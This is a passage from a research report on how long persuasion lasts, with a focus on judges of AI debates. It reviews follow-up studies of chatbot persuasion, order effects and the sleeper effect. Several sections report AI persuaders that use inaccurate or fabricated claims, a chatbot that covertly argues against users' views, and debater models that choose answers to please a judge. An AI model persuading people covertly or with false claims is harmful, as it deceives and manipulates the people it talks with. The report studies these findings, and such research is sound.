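| 20% | 3.5 days | 64% | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| 35% | 1.9 days | 57% | 40% | 35% | 35% |

This problem affects published results too. In a study with two rounds of questions, researchers told people about the scientific consensus on climate change, and 40% of the effect remained 26 days later. The effect could have been fading to zero with a half-life of about 20 days, or it could equally have dropped to 40% in the first weekend and stayed there.

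A third measurement helps, and in this example it helps more if taken late, because the curves are at most 11 percentage points apart on day 3 but 33 apart on day 30. Depending on the curve, 0.3, 3 or 5 points of the 15-point effect would remain on day 30. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, which is small enough to distinguish a lasting share of 35% from none, though 20% would be borderline. With only 200, the third measurement would not show which curve is right. Testing the two-part model itself, and not just fitting it, requires a fourth measurement, because some values of d and k will usually match three measurements exactly.

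Even with a long series of measurements, the estimated half-life can depend on which curve is fitted, so a reported half-life means little unless the reader knows the curve. Hill and colleagues fitted several curves to the same presidential data and got a half-life of 11 days from an exponential curve but 2 days from a power curve, which drops steeply at first and then more and more slowly. They preferred the curves that flattened out, partly because a cruder comparison of recent and older advertisements showed the same pattern.

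The newspaper articles are probably the closest guide for the car ban, because their readers, like judges in a debate, spent a few minutes with a policy argument and knew that questions would follow. A team might therefore ask some judges again after about ten days and others after a month. If the two groups gave similar results, the team would have some reason to think the fading was mostly over.

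### What separates lasting effects from brief ones

Total contact time can't fully explain why some effects last longer than others. The doorstep conversations took ten minutes and an advertisement is over in seconds, but people saw the Texas advertisements many times. Hill and colleagues estimate that a heavy week of advertising there meant about ten viewings per household. If each lasted 30 seconds, that is five minutes in total, longer than most people spent on a newspaper article whose effect was still visible a month later.

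Active participation looks more promising. The Miami canvassers asked voters to explain their views, to describe a time when someone had judged them for being different, and to say at the end whether the conversation had changed their minds. Hill and colleagues mention older laboratory experiments in which persuasion often lasted longer when people had to write out their reactions to a message, which fits the idea that thinking about an argument prolongs its effect. However, the Miami researchers did not compare their conversations with a version in which the canvasser did all the talking, and they say they can't be certain what made the effect last. A judge who questions the debaters and writes a justification is also participating, so her verdict may last longer than a silent reader's, whichever side she chose.

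Familiarity with the topic appears to make persuasion smaller but slower to fade. In Hill and colleagues' simulation, showing twice as many advertisements as the opponent gained a candidate about 2.5 points on the same day in the smaller races, but only 0.5 in the presidential race. Voters knew more about the presidential race and had mostly made up their minds. After ten days, the presidential effect was larger. Similarly, effects were large and brief among the least educated voters, and smaller but longer-lasting among those with a middle level of education. Hill and colleagues think that people who care less about a choice rely more on memory, but say this needs confirmation. If they are right, a large immediate effect on an obscure question is a reason to expect low retention rather than deep persuasion.

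The form of the question may also matter. Baum and colleagues found that the effect persisted more clearly when people picked particular companies to break up than when the researchers combined several answers into a measure of general attitude. A verdict for or against a car ban is likewise a specific choice.

Repetition is the factor that affects a debate most directly, because a debater can use it deliberately. Baum and colleagues tested whether reading two partisan news articles persuades people more than reading one, but their estimates were too imprecise to tell. No combination of first and second article had more than 148 readers, and the researchers calculate that a proper test would need an unrealistically large number of people.

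*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* describes a more informative experiment, with 2,588 people and five waves of questions. Some people received one message about climate change and others received three, either two days or a week apart. Three messages persuaded people no more than one did, but the effect lasted longer at first. A week after treatment, its durability was 83% with three messages and 32% with one. After eight weeks the difference had gone, and only 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded. The experiment found no sign of a backlash, but in other research summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, repeated climate messages tired readers who distrusted scientific authority and made them less supportive.

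Persuasion that lasts longer without being stronger is what one would expect if repetition mainly slows forgetting. A debater who tells the ambulance story in all three rounds might then gain nothing in the immediate verdict but still do better in the delayed one. If the judge gives the same verdict a week later, the repetition could be the reason, and going by the climate figures, that advantage might take two months to disappear.

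## What remains after persuasion by an AI in conversation

Unlike an advertisement or a newspaper article, an AI in conversation can ask the judge why she opposes a car ban and reply to that reason. Several teams have had people talk with a single AI and then asked them the same questions again, between ten days and ten months later. No second AI argued the other side, but these follow-ups are probably the closest evidence on how long an AI's arguments affect opinion.

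### Moral dilemmas after two weeks

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with a version of GPT-4o and judged it again. For 60 of them, the model argued from deontology, the view that some moral rules hold whatever the consequences. For the other 64, it argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Two weeks after that, everyone judged the dilemmas a third time, alone.

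Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their scores for deontological judgment and by 0.98 in their scores for utilitarian judgment. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73, about 59% and 74% of their original size. As in the car-ban test with two versions of one debate, the gap between the randomly assigned groups measures persuasion even though no control group talked about an unrelated topic.

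Lyu and colleagues have too little data to support their claims that the decay is slight and that the persistence is a sign of deep internalisation. With about 60 people in each group, each of those gaps has a margin of error of nearly 0.4 standard deviations, so true retention could be far lower than 59% or close to complete. The participants had also exchanged about 50 messages each with the model on the same dilemmas they judged again, and some may have remembered what they decided.

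The effect of a conversation with an AI that mostly asked questions had not visibly faded after two weeks. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) randomly assigned 400 people to either an unrelated conversation or a guided one about intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong. The AI explained the idea, then asked people to apply it and invent examples. The effect on a seven-point questionnaire was 0.19 points both immediately afterwards and two weeks later.

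However, the confidence interval for the change between those two measurements ran from −0.09 to +0.09, so a loss of nearly half the effect would have been hard to detect. The participants also rated their own humility after a lesson on what humble answers look like, and they could have remembered the lesson without becoming any more willing to change their minds.

### Policies and elections after a month

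In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had UK adults discuss a political issue with an AI that argued for an assigned position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. A month later, the team recontacted people who had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36% of the immediate persuasive effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another.

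Those figures come from the preprint. When the journal *Science* published the work, David Rand, one of its senior authors, gave the news agency AFP a higher figure. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports his estimate that around half of the effect remained in Britain after a month. The preprint describes the analysis behind its percentages, while Rand gave a round number in an email to a reporter, so 40% seems the safer figure to use.

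Rand was also a senior author of an election study led by Hause Lin. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot that promoted one candidate or the other, then measured changes in their opinions and voting intentions. Vanguard reports that before the 2024 US presidential election, the chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, they moved opposition supporters by up to ten points.

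Rand told AFP that a third of the effect remained in the United States after a month, and PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* gives about the same share. The original effect was four points, so little more than one point remained, in a contest about which most voters had long since made up their minds. Research on campaign advertising suggested that persuasion is smaller but fades more slowly when people know a topic well. The American effect was small, as this suggests, but the share that remained was no larger than for the British policies.

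### Conspiracy theories and myths after two months

The best-known early follow-up concerned factual beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand published an experiment in which more than 2,000 people gave their reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, and an AI replied to those reasons over three rounds. According to Corbett and Tangen's summary in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), belief fell by roughly 20% on average, and the effects persisted two months later.

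Corbett and Tangen then tried the method on myths about psychology, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. They recruited 375 people, asked them to rate 16 myths from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and picked the one each person believed most strongly. Some participants discussed that myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to correct it. Others read a textbook-style passage on the same myth or talked with the AI about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The table shows the average belief in the chosen myth among people who answered every time.

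| Group | Before | Straight after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Unrelated conversation | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

Belief fell by ten points over the two months even among people whom nobody had corrected, so the first row alone is not enough to conclude that the tutored group kept 88% of its improvement. Regression to the mean is a likely reason for the drop, because Corbett and Tangen had selected the highest of each person's 16 ratings. On the day itself, people could also remember the rating they had given a few minutes earlier and repeat it.

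The tutor's effect, compared with a control group that had an unrelated conversation, shrank from 33 points to 27 after ten days and 18 after two months. This means 83% and then 55% of the original effect remained. Most of the loss came from the control group's ratings going down, and less from tutored people returning to the myth. The textbook passage retained 60% and then 38% of its effect.

Corbett and Tangen conclude that the tutor's advantage over the textbook had diminished after two months, because it was no longer statistically significant. But the difference had hardly changed. Adjusted for people's initial beliefs, it was 9.8 points immediately afterwards, 12.2 after ten days and 8.1 after two months. The last estimate was too imprecise to exclude zero because fewer people remained in the study and ratings varied widely. The loss of significance is therefore weak evidence that the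 two groups had converged.

### The re-survey of September 2026

The experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded elite debaters have by far the longest follow-up. The conversations took place between October 2025 and May 2026. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked for new answers from everyone who had talked with the AI systems, the human persuaders or the neutral chatbot. In the three experiments on policy, 2,782 people responded, about 69% of the original participants, which is a good response rate after so long. The median wait was ten months in two of the experiments and five months in the third.

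These people had discussed one or more of ten British policy proposals without being told whether the persuader was human. The AI persuaders were six models, ranging from ChatGPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included paid online workers, professional canvassers and the debaters. In the re-survey, participants rated their agreement with each proposal on the same three scales as before. The table shows the persuasion effect for the conversations the re-survey covered, in points out of 100 relative to the neutral conversation.

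| Persuader | Straight after | 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

Most of the AI's effect had faded, but a small part was still detectable, and the AI systems were still 1.5 points more persuasive than the people (interval 0.5 to 2.4). Hackenburg and colleagues point out that inattention or a wish to please the researchers does not easily explain an effect that lasts for months. They had some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster than the human one, since its long, quick messages left little time to think of objections, but they found no sign of that.

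The shares in the last column are uncertain. Even if the immediate effect is treated as exact, the interval runs from about 3% to 26% for the AI and from below zero to 26% for human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore say only that the AI retained at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. They also did not preregister the follow-up (publish their plan for it in advance).

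Dropout is a smaller worry here than in most long follow-ups. Participants held about four conversations each, and a computer assigned the persuader anew each time. When someone didn't return, the researchers often lost both persuasive and neutral conversations, which helps keep the comparison balanced. Return rates were similar for the AI and human conditions, and the AI's lead over human persuaders remained when the researchers accounted for missing participants in several ways. Those checks provide less support for the 1.9 points, which depend on the comparison with the neutral conversation.

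As with the newspaper articles, the average doesn't show whether a few people kept their whole new opinion or everyone kept a little of it. The difference is large for a yes-or-no verdict. Among participants who first opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked with an AI supported it straight afterwards. If one in seven had kept their whole new opinion, those people would still support it ten months later. If everyone had kept a seventh of the shift, almost none would, because someone who had moved from 40 to 60 on the scale would be back at about 43.

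In a separate experiment, participants talked about the charity Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and decided again, and neither persuader had a detectable effect. The difference between the two was then 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so at most about a third of the AI's original 15-pence lead could have remained.

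This doesn't necessarily mean the donors had forgotten the argument. Someone who gave in the spring may feel in September that she has done her share. Donating again also costs money, unlike repeating a verdict.

### What a short wait would leave

The one-month and ten-month results can be used to check whether the effect shrinks exponentially. If it does, and 40% is left after one month, then 0.4^10, or about 0.01%, is left after ten months. An effect of 12.9 points would have fallen to about a thousandth of a point, but Hackenburg and colleagues found 1.9 points.

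The two-part curve, in which a share d of the effect lasts and the rest fades, can match both results. Setting d to 0.14 and retention after 30 days to 0.40 gives

0.40 = 0.14 + 0.86e^(−30k)

so k is about 0.04 per day, and the fading part has a half-life of about 17 days. After one week, 79% of the whole effect would still be there.

Alternatively, the effect might have no lasting part and keep shrinking for years, but ever more slowly. For example, the curve (1 + t/5.4)^(−0.487), with t in days, also passes through 40% at one month and 14% at ten months. The table compares the three.

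| Curve | 1 week | 2 weeks | 1 month | 2 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 81% | 65% | 40% | 16% | 0.01% |
| Two-part, d = 0.14 | 79% | 63% | 40% | 22% | 14% |
| Ever slower | 67% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 14% |

On all three curves, a judge who returns after a week still has at least two thirds of the persuasion effect. In the worked example of the car ban, 6 of the 15 points were left after a week. With the two-part curve, nearly 12 would be left, and a verdict taken then would mostly repeat the immediate one. Waiting for four half-lives of the fading part would take about ten weeks.

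This is only an illustration, because it combines different studies. The one-month figure comes from conversations with GPT-4o, and the ten-month figure comes from conversations with several models, most of them newer, about a different set of policies. Some of the "ten-month" answers were collected after five months. The uncertainty about d matters little for the first week, since 76% to 80% of the effect remains after a week for any value of d between 3% and 26%. If half the effect remained after a month, as Rand's figure suggests, 84% would remain after a week.

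How quickly the effect fades within the first month matters more, and neither study measured it. Newspaper articles lost half of their effect by day 10 and little more by day 30. If the effects of AI conversations about policy fade the same way, waiting ten days would remove most of what waiting a month removes. The results for myths (83% of the effect left after ten days) and moral dilemmas (59% and 74% after two weeks) suggest slower fading, but they concern other kinds of belief. Until researchers recontact people at several points in the first few weeks, a team would be wise not to rely on a single verdict taken after a week.

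### Why the results differ

Corrections of myths lasted better than changes in policy views. The tutor kept 55% of its effect after two months, while the British policy conversations had kept about 40% after only one. One plausible reason is that a person whom an AI has talked into supporting a car ban will soon hear objections from a neighbour who needs to drive, while a person who learns that we use the whole brain is unlikely to hear a good argument to the contrary that month.

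The use of facts can't easily explain why persuasion lasts longer on some subjects than on others, because facts seem to make it stronger on all of them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that gave relevant facts and counterarguments but wasn't told to persuade reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. Only the version told to avoid evidence and reasoned argument did clearly worse. The election chatbots also lost more than half of their persuasive power without facts, according to PsyPost, and in the re-surveyed experiments the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its immediate effect. These comparisons also measured the size of the effect on the day rather than how long it lasted.

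Tailored rebuttal may also help persuasion last. The conspiracy and myth experiments began by asking people why they held the belief, and the AI then answered those reasons. People whose reasons have been rebutted may have less cause to return to the belief. Retention was higher with the tutor than with the textbook (55% against 38%), which is consistent with this, but the tutored group also had to write replies, so the gain could come from taking part. In policy conversations, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told some models about the participant's initial opinion and reasons, or trained them on such information, and this added less than half a point on average, even on the day of the conversation.

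The studies also differ in whom they recruited. Corbett and Tangen's participants rated their chosen myth at about 90 out of 100, so their ratings had plenty of room to fall and could be expected to drift down anyway. The British policy experiments recruited people with all kinds of views. In the experiments that led to the re-survey, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started at the lower quartile of agreement and 3.7 points among those at the upper quartile, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move. A judge who starts undecided about the car ban may resemble neither group.

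Finally, dropout differed between groups and between studies. After two months, 20% of Corbett and Tangen's control group had dropped out, compared with 11% of the tutored group and 8% of the textbook group. The dropouts' initial beliefs were similar to those of the people who stayed, which is mildly reassuring, but we don't know how their beliefs changed afterwards. Asking for more sessions makes dropout worse. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults discussed one topic with the same AI once a week for four weeks. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four conversations, and 770 remained after quality checks. Those who finished may be unusually interested in the topic or patient with the AI.

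### Conversations that people did not sign up for

Everyone in these follow-ups had agreed to take part in a study, usually for pay, and then talked with an AI that argued openly and stayed on the subject. To test something closer to ordinary use, Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

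Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to persuaders better than any human, the results should be visible, and he finds no evidence of them. But covert persuasion is hard to observe, so Kalla's randomised comparison is the stronger evidence.

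Kalla's two kinds of persuasion differ in several ways. The quiet chatbot had to wait for an opening, and many people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The experiment therefore can't show whether quiet arguments are weak or just rare. It also compares kinds of exposure rather than different delays, so it doesn't measure how much of the persuasion lasts.

A debate judge is like the people who had the open conversation, because she has been asked to read the arguments and answer. Kalla's small figure is therefore no reason to think that debaters would barely move her. It is more useful for thinking about the time between her two verdicts. If she uses a chatbot for recipes and emails during that time, it will probably have little influence on her view of the car ban. But if she asks it whether the city should ban cars, she has started a second persuasive conversation.

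### One persuader or two

In all these experiments, the AI could choose what to mention and nobody replied for the other side. A large part of its advantage came from the number of claims it made. In the experiments with elite debaters, an unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters were after coaching. Two AI debaters with the same word limit don't have this advantage over each other, but one can still win with better evidence or a better story. The 14% retention figure comes from conversations with many unanswered claims, so it is a poor guide to how long the effect of better evidence or a better story lasts.

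An opponent might make persuasion last longer or fade sooner. After a one-sided conversation, some of the fading may occur because people meet the counterarguments later. A debate judge has already heard the main counterarguments, so she may have fewer left to discover during the wait. But she has also heard the losing side's arguments, and she may remember one of them later.

Unlike debate judges, the participants also rated only their own agreement with a proposal. Nobody asked them to declare a winner or told them that a decision depended on their answer. A judge who has announced a verdict may defend it in a way that a survey participant has no reason to.

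Debate also differs from conversation in that an opponent has a reason to expose false claims, such as a false figure for the permit backlog, before the judge gives her immediate verdict. In conversations with an AI, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. It is not known how much of the 1.9 points left in the re-survey came from claims that an opponent would have exposed.

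For the policies, we also can't tell whether the 11 points faded because people recovered from a mistake or because they forgot something they had rightly learned. The myths are known to be false, and the tutored group's average belief in them rose from 50 to 57 between the tenth day and the end of the second month, so their later answers were less accurate on average.

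## When the judge has heard both sides: speaking order and delay

In most debates, one side has to speak first. When the car-ban debate ends, the judge has just read about the permit backlog, while the opening case for quieter streets is several screens back. A week later, neither argument is fresh, and their relative influence on her may have shifted even if she has heard nothing new. Research on one-sided messages can't show whether this happens.

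A primacy effect favors the side that goes first, and a recency effect favors the side that goes last. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* illustrates primacy with a man described as envious, stubborn, critical, impulsive, industrious and intelligent, who probably makes a worse impression than he would if the list were reversed. According to Steven Smith's *Primacy/Recency Effects*, a 1957 book by the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale examined these effects in debates and other opposing messages. Many experiments had found primacy, others recency, and some neither.

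### A trial in two halves

Miller and Campbell (1959) studied whether timing decides which effect appears. They edited the transcript of a court case about a defective vaporiser, putting everything that supported the plaintiff into one long block and everything that supported the other side into another. They then varied the gap between the two blocks and the wait before people gave their judgment. LibreTexts reports three of the combinations:

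- People who heard the blocks back to back and judged at once showed no order effect.
- People who heard them back to back and judged a week later favoured the side they had heard first.
- People who heard the blocks a week apart and judged straight after the second favoured the side they had heard last.

The first two groups heard the same material with the same timing and differed only in how long they waited before giving a verdict. An experimenter who collected only immediate verdicts would have concluded that speaking order made no difference.

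### A model based on fading influence

Miller and Campbell's explanation starts from the idea that a speech loses influence as it ages. Let f(a) be the influence that a speech still has at age a. If g is the gap between the speeches and t is the wait after the second one, the second speech has age t at the time of judgment and the first has age t + g. If they were equally strong to begin with, then

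tilt towards the second speaker = f(t) − f(t + g)

Suppose that f(a) = 1/(1 + a), with a in weeks, so that a speech has half its influence left after one week and a third after two. If the speeches are one week apart and people judge immediately after the second, the tilt toward the second is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. If they judge a week later, it is 0.50 − 0.33 = 0.17, and after four weeks it is only 0.03. The tilt shrinks because the older speech loses influence more slowly than the newer one. A longer gap between the speeches should increase the tilt, and with a two-week gap the immediate tilt is 0.67.

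This formula can't produce primacy. The newer speech always has at least as much influence as the older one, so the tilt can fall to zero but never below it. To explain why people favoured the first side after a week, the model needs another assumption, which is that the first speech has a lasting advantage simply from being first. Smith describes the proposed reason as interference, meaning that the first message gets in the way of people's processing of the second. If p stands for this advantage, the formula becomes

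tilt towards the second speaker = f(t) − f(t + g) − p

The table compares the formula with the results, using p = 0.10 as an arbitrary example. A negative tilt favours the first speaker.

| Gap | Wait | Tilt without p | Tilt with p = 0.10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | −0.10 | No order effect |
| None | 1 week | 0 | −0.10 | Primacy |
| 1 week | None | 0.50 | 0.40 | Recency |

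The first row still doesn't fit, because a constant advantage for the first speaker should show up immediately. The model can fit it if influence drops much faster in the first hour than this curve does. Even when the two blocks are presented back to back, the judge finishes the second one later, so it is fresher. That could give the second side a brief lead that hides the first side's advantage. After a week, only the first side's advantage would be left. This is plausible, but the right choice of curve and p can fit almost any pattern of results, so the model needed tests of its separate predictions.

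### Tests of the model

Two predictions are that recency, the advantage of speaking last, weakens when people wait before judging and grows when the gap between the speeches is longer. According to Smith, some data supported the idea that influence fades, but the findings as a whole were not straightforward.

The prediction about the gap is hard to test if influence falls steeply at first and then levels off, because once the steep fall is over, a longer gap barely weakens the first speech further. If f(a) = 1/(1 + a) with a in hours instead of weeks, the immediate tilt is 0.96 after a one-day gap and 0.99 after a one-week gap, a difference too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. If people showed no more recency after the longer gap, that would count against a slow, steady decline, but not necessarily against the whole idea.

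Memory is a weaker part of the explanation. Miller and Campbell found that how much people remembered did not account for how their opinions changed, even though people who heard the two sides a week apart remembered much more about the last one, which would seem to explain why they favoured it (LibreTexts). Insko (1964) also studied both memory and opinion, and this line of research gave little support to the view that persuasion depends on remembering the message. This fits the earlier point that people can keep an opinion after forgetting what led to it. The curve f is therefore better understood as a speech's remaining influence than as how much of it people can recall. Giving judges a memory test along with the delayed verdict would be useful, but their scores wouldn't show which side the delay had helped.

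The formula also assumes that a speech can only lose influence, although an argument that an opponent has refuted may sometimes regain some.

### How much the judge thinks

Which side gains depends on more than timing. In *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994) proposed that it also depends on elaboration, which is how much a person thinks about the content of an argument. In two experiments, they varied the order of two opposing messages and how relevant the topic was to readers. The first message had more influence on readers' final judgment when the situation encouraged them to think a lot, while the last message had more influence when it didn't.

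One possible reason is that a person who thinks hard about the first message forms a firm opinion and then examines the second more critically, while a person who is barely paying attention has no such opinion to defend and relies on whatever they heard last. Distraction had a similar effect in the three experiments of *Making judgments in a two-sequence cue environment*, where consumers judged a product from a strong sign of quality and a weak one. Undistracted consumers rated the product higher when the strong sign came first, and distracted consumers rated it higher when the strong sign came last.

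If this explanation is right, being careful does not protect judges from order effects. A judge who cycles to work and has thought about the car ban for years may give the opening speaker an advantage because she takes the question seriously.

However, Smith also describes work by Philip Tetlock and others that found both primacy and recency effects tended to shrink when people felt personally responsible for a decision or thought it was important. The two findings are compatible if responsibility makes people keep an open mind until they have heard everything, while personal relevance makes them start forming an opinion straight away. This is a guess, but a team could easily test it by telling some judges before the debate that they will have to justify their verdict.

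### Speaking order in AI debates

In Miller and Campbell's experiment, each side spoke once, in a long block. AI debaters usually alternate short turns, so each side speaks both early and late, and the last two speeches are only minutes apart. With time measured in weeks, the curve gives an immediate tilt of about 0.001 for a ten-minute gap, so a judge should show practically no recency effect. Yet several experiments have found sizeable order effects, in both directions.

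In the best-known result, the second speaker has the advantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates between pairs of AI models on 145 questions of morality and opinion. In the sequential format, the second debater reads the first debater's argument before replying in the same round. The second debater won far more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings, the exception being OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A single AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave all the verdicts.

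The second debater also had one more chance to attack its opponent's arguments, and nobody could answer its final statement. A human judge with a perfect memory might reasonably favour a debater with these advantages, so the effect isn't purely due to recency.

How the debaters got their positions is also a problem. The first debater always chose which answer to defend, after reading a description of the judge that Carro and colleagues had written to clash with the debater's beliefs. Models often chose the answer that such a judge would like, but the real judge had no such personality and was told to be objective. The second debater may therefore often have been left with the answer that the models actually believed, and the same research found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Swapping the two models' roles doesn't solve this, because if both choose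 the same answer, that answer goes first both times.

Across all the sequential debates on a question, the judge chose the same answer about 86% of the time on average, whichever models were debating. The answer itself clearly had a strong effect on the verdict, so an imbalance in which answers went second could easily be mistaken for an effect of speaking order. The experiment is a good reason to avoid the sequential format, but it doesn't show how large the second speaker's advantage is.

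In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues avoided giving one side an extra rebuttal by having both debaters write each turn simultaneously, without seeing the other's. This format also lets researchers show the same debate with either side first. A judge still has to read one side's turn before the other's, so the experiment used two versions of each debate, with the arguments in opposite orders.

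Research on groups of AI agents that discuss a question and then decide by majority vote also gives conflicting results. In *When Order Matters* (2026), a strong model had substantially more influence on the group's answer when it spoke before two weaker ones than when it spoke after them. The groups were also less accurate when it spoke last. But these groups had no separate judge, and later speakers could adopt the first speaker's answer, which a debater with an assigned side can't do.

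*Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) describes agents that argued over whether a text was relevant to a search query. Reversing their order left 654 of 676 outcomes unchanged. Of the other 22, 8 changed in one direction and 14 in the other, a split that could easily be due to chance. But that count covered only cases where the agents reached agreement, and speaking order is more likely to matter in the close cases they could not settle.

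The most relevant evidence on human judges favours the first speaker. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges read six alternating turns about a detective story and then named the culprit. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, even though the second side always had the last word. In the debates without added rhetorical tricks, the figures were 75% and 32%.

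The side with the right answer opened in two of the four stories and closed in the other two, so Liu and colleagues consider the order balanced. But each story appeared in only one order, so the effect of speaking first can't be separated from the story's difficulty. Among judges who explained their reasoning, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another. Readers of the original story had also often thought the wrong suspect guilty. With only four stories, the two in which the right side spoke first might have been the easier ones.

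If the effect is real, the opening turns may be the reason. The judges had not read the stories, so the first speaker introduced the case and chose which facts they saw first. The judges were also probably thinking fairly hard, since they had to spend a minimum time on each turn and earned a bonus for a correct answer. Haugtvedt and Wegener would expect primacy under those conditions. Showing each debate to half the judges in one order and half in the other would show whether the opening turns are responsible, though debaters would have to argue a sequential debate again to reverse its order.

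### Whether waiting removes the bias

Waiting would change nothing for an AI judge like the one in the 2025 experiment. For a human judge, the effect of waiting depends on why the second speaker has an advantage. If the advantage exists because the last speech is fresher, it should disappear quickly. With the curve measured in hours, a ten-minute gap gives a tilt of 0.14 immediately and almost zero the next day. In that case, the team could wait one night instead of a week.

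But if the second speaker gains from an unanswered rebuttal, waiting may not help. Suppose the second speaker ends the car-ban debate by claiming that the permit office is about to lose half its staff. The claim may be false, but the other debater has no turn left to correct it. A judge who remembers the claim a week later still hasn't heard a reply, though she may have looked into it herself. Having the debaters write their turns simultaneously, or giving the first speaker a short final reply, would address the problem more directly.

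A delay could also create a new bias. Miller and Campbell's participants showed no order effect when they judged immediately after two back-to-back cases, but favoured the first side when they judged a week later. If AI debates work the same way, a verdict that leans towards the second speaker on the day could lean towards the first speaker a week later. Their result comes from two long blocks of trial testimony, so it is only a reason for caution.

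This affects the retention calculation. Suppose the team runs the car-ban debate in both orders, and 45% of the control group choose "yes" both times. The table shows invented figures for the debate group.

| Share choosing "yes" | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" side speaks first | 52% | 53% |
| "Yes" side speaks second | 58% | 49% |
| Average of both orders | 55% | 51% |

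If the "yes" side had always spoken second, the persuasion effect would have appeared to fall from 13 points to 4, a retention of 31%. Averaged over both orders, it falls from 10 points to 6, a retention of 60%. The team can't detect this difference from the control group, whose members didn't read a debate. It therefore needs to assign the order at random, and it should report the results for each order as well as the average. Measuring the order effect takes many judges. With 200 in each order, the difference between the two shares has a margin of error of about 10 points, and even with 2,000 in each it is about 3 points.

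The gap between AI debaters' turns is tiny, but the gap between the debate and something else the judge hears that week can be long. If she asks a chatbot about the car ban on the sixth day and gives her delayed verdict on the seventh, the debate is a week old and the chatbot's answer is a day old. On the curve measured in weeks, the tilt towards the chatbot is 0.875 − 0.50, or about 0.38, assuming its answer was as persuasive as the debate. The exact number means little because the curve was chosen for illustration. But Miller and Campbell found recency when people heard the second side a week after the first and judged immediately, and a judge who reads up on the question just before answering again is in a similar position.

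## Arguments that gain force with time: the sleeper effect

An argument can also gain influence during the wait. Suppose the "yes" side of the car-ban debate tells its story of an ambulance stuck behind private cars, and its opponent replies that roadworks had closed the street that day. The judge accepts the reply and disregards the story. Three weeks later she remembers the ambulance but no longer thinks of the roadworks, and she favours the ban more than she did right after the debate.

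In psychology, a sleeper effect is a delayed rise in a message's influence. It usually involves a discounting cue, which is information that gives the audience a reason to distrust the message. If the cue's influence fades before the message's does, waiting can make a judgment worse.

### From army films to Pravda

During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues studied whether the US Army's propaganda films changed soldiers' opinions. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) recounts that the gap in opinion between soldiers who had seen a film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks than after five days. Of the several explanations Hovland's team offered in 1949, the most influential was that people forget where a claim came from sooner than they forget the claim, so their distrust of the source wears off.

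To test this, Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people articles in 1951 and attributed them to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trusted sources persuaded people more at first, but their influence then shrank. Agreement with the distrusted sources rose by 0.13 to 0.32 standard deviations across the four topics, which included nuclear submarines and antihistamines, but none of these rises is statistically distinguishable from zero.

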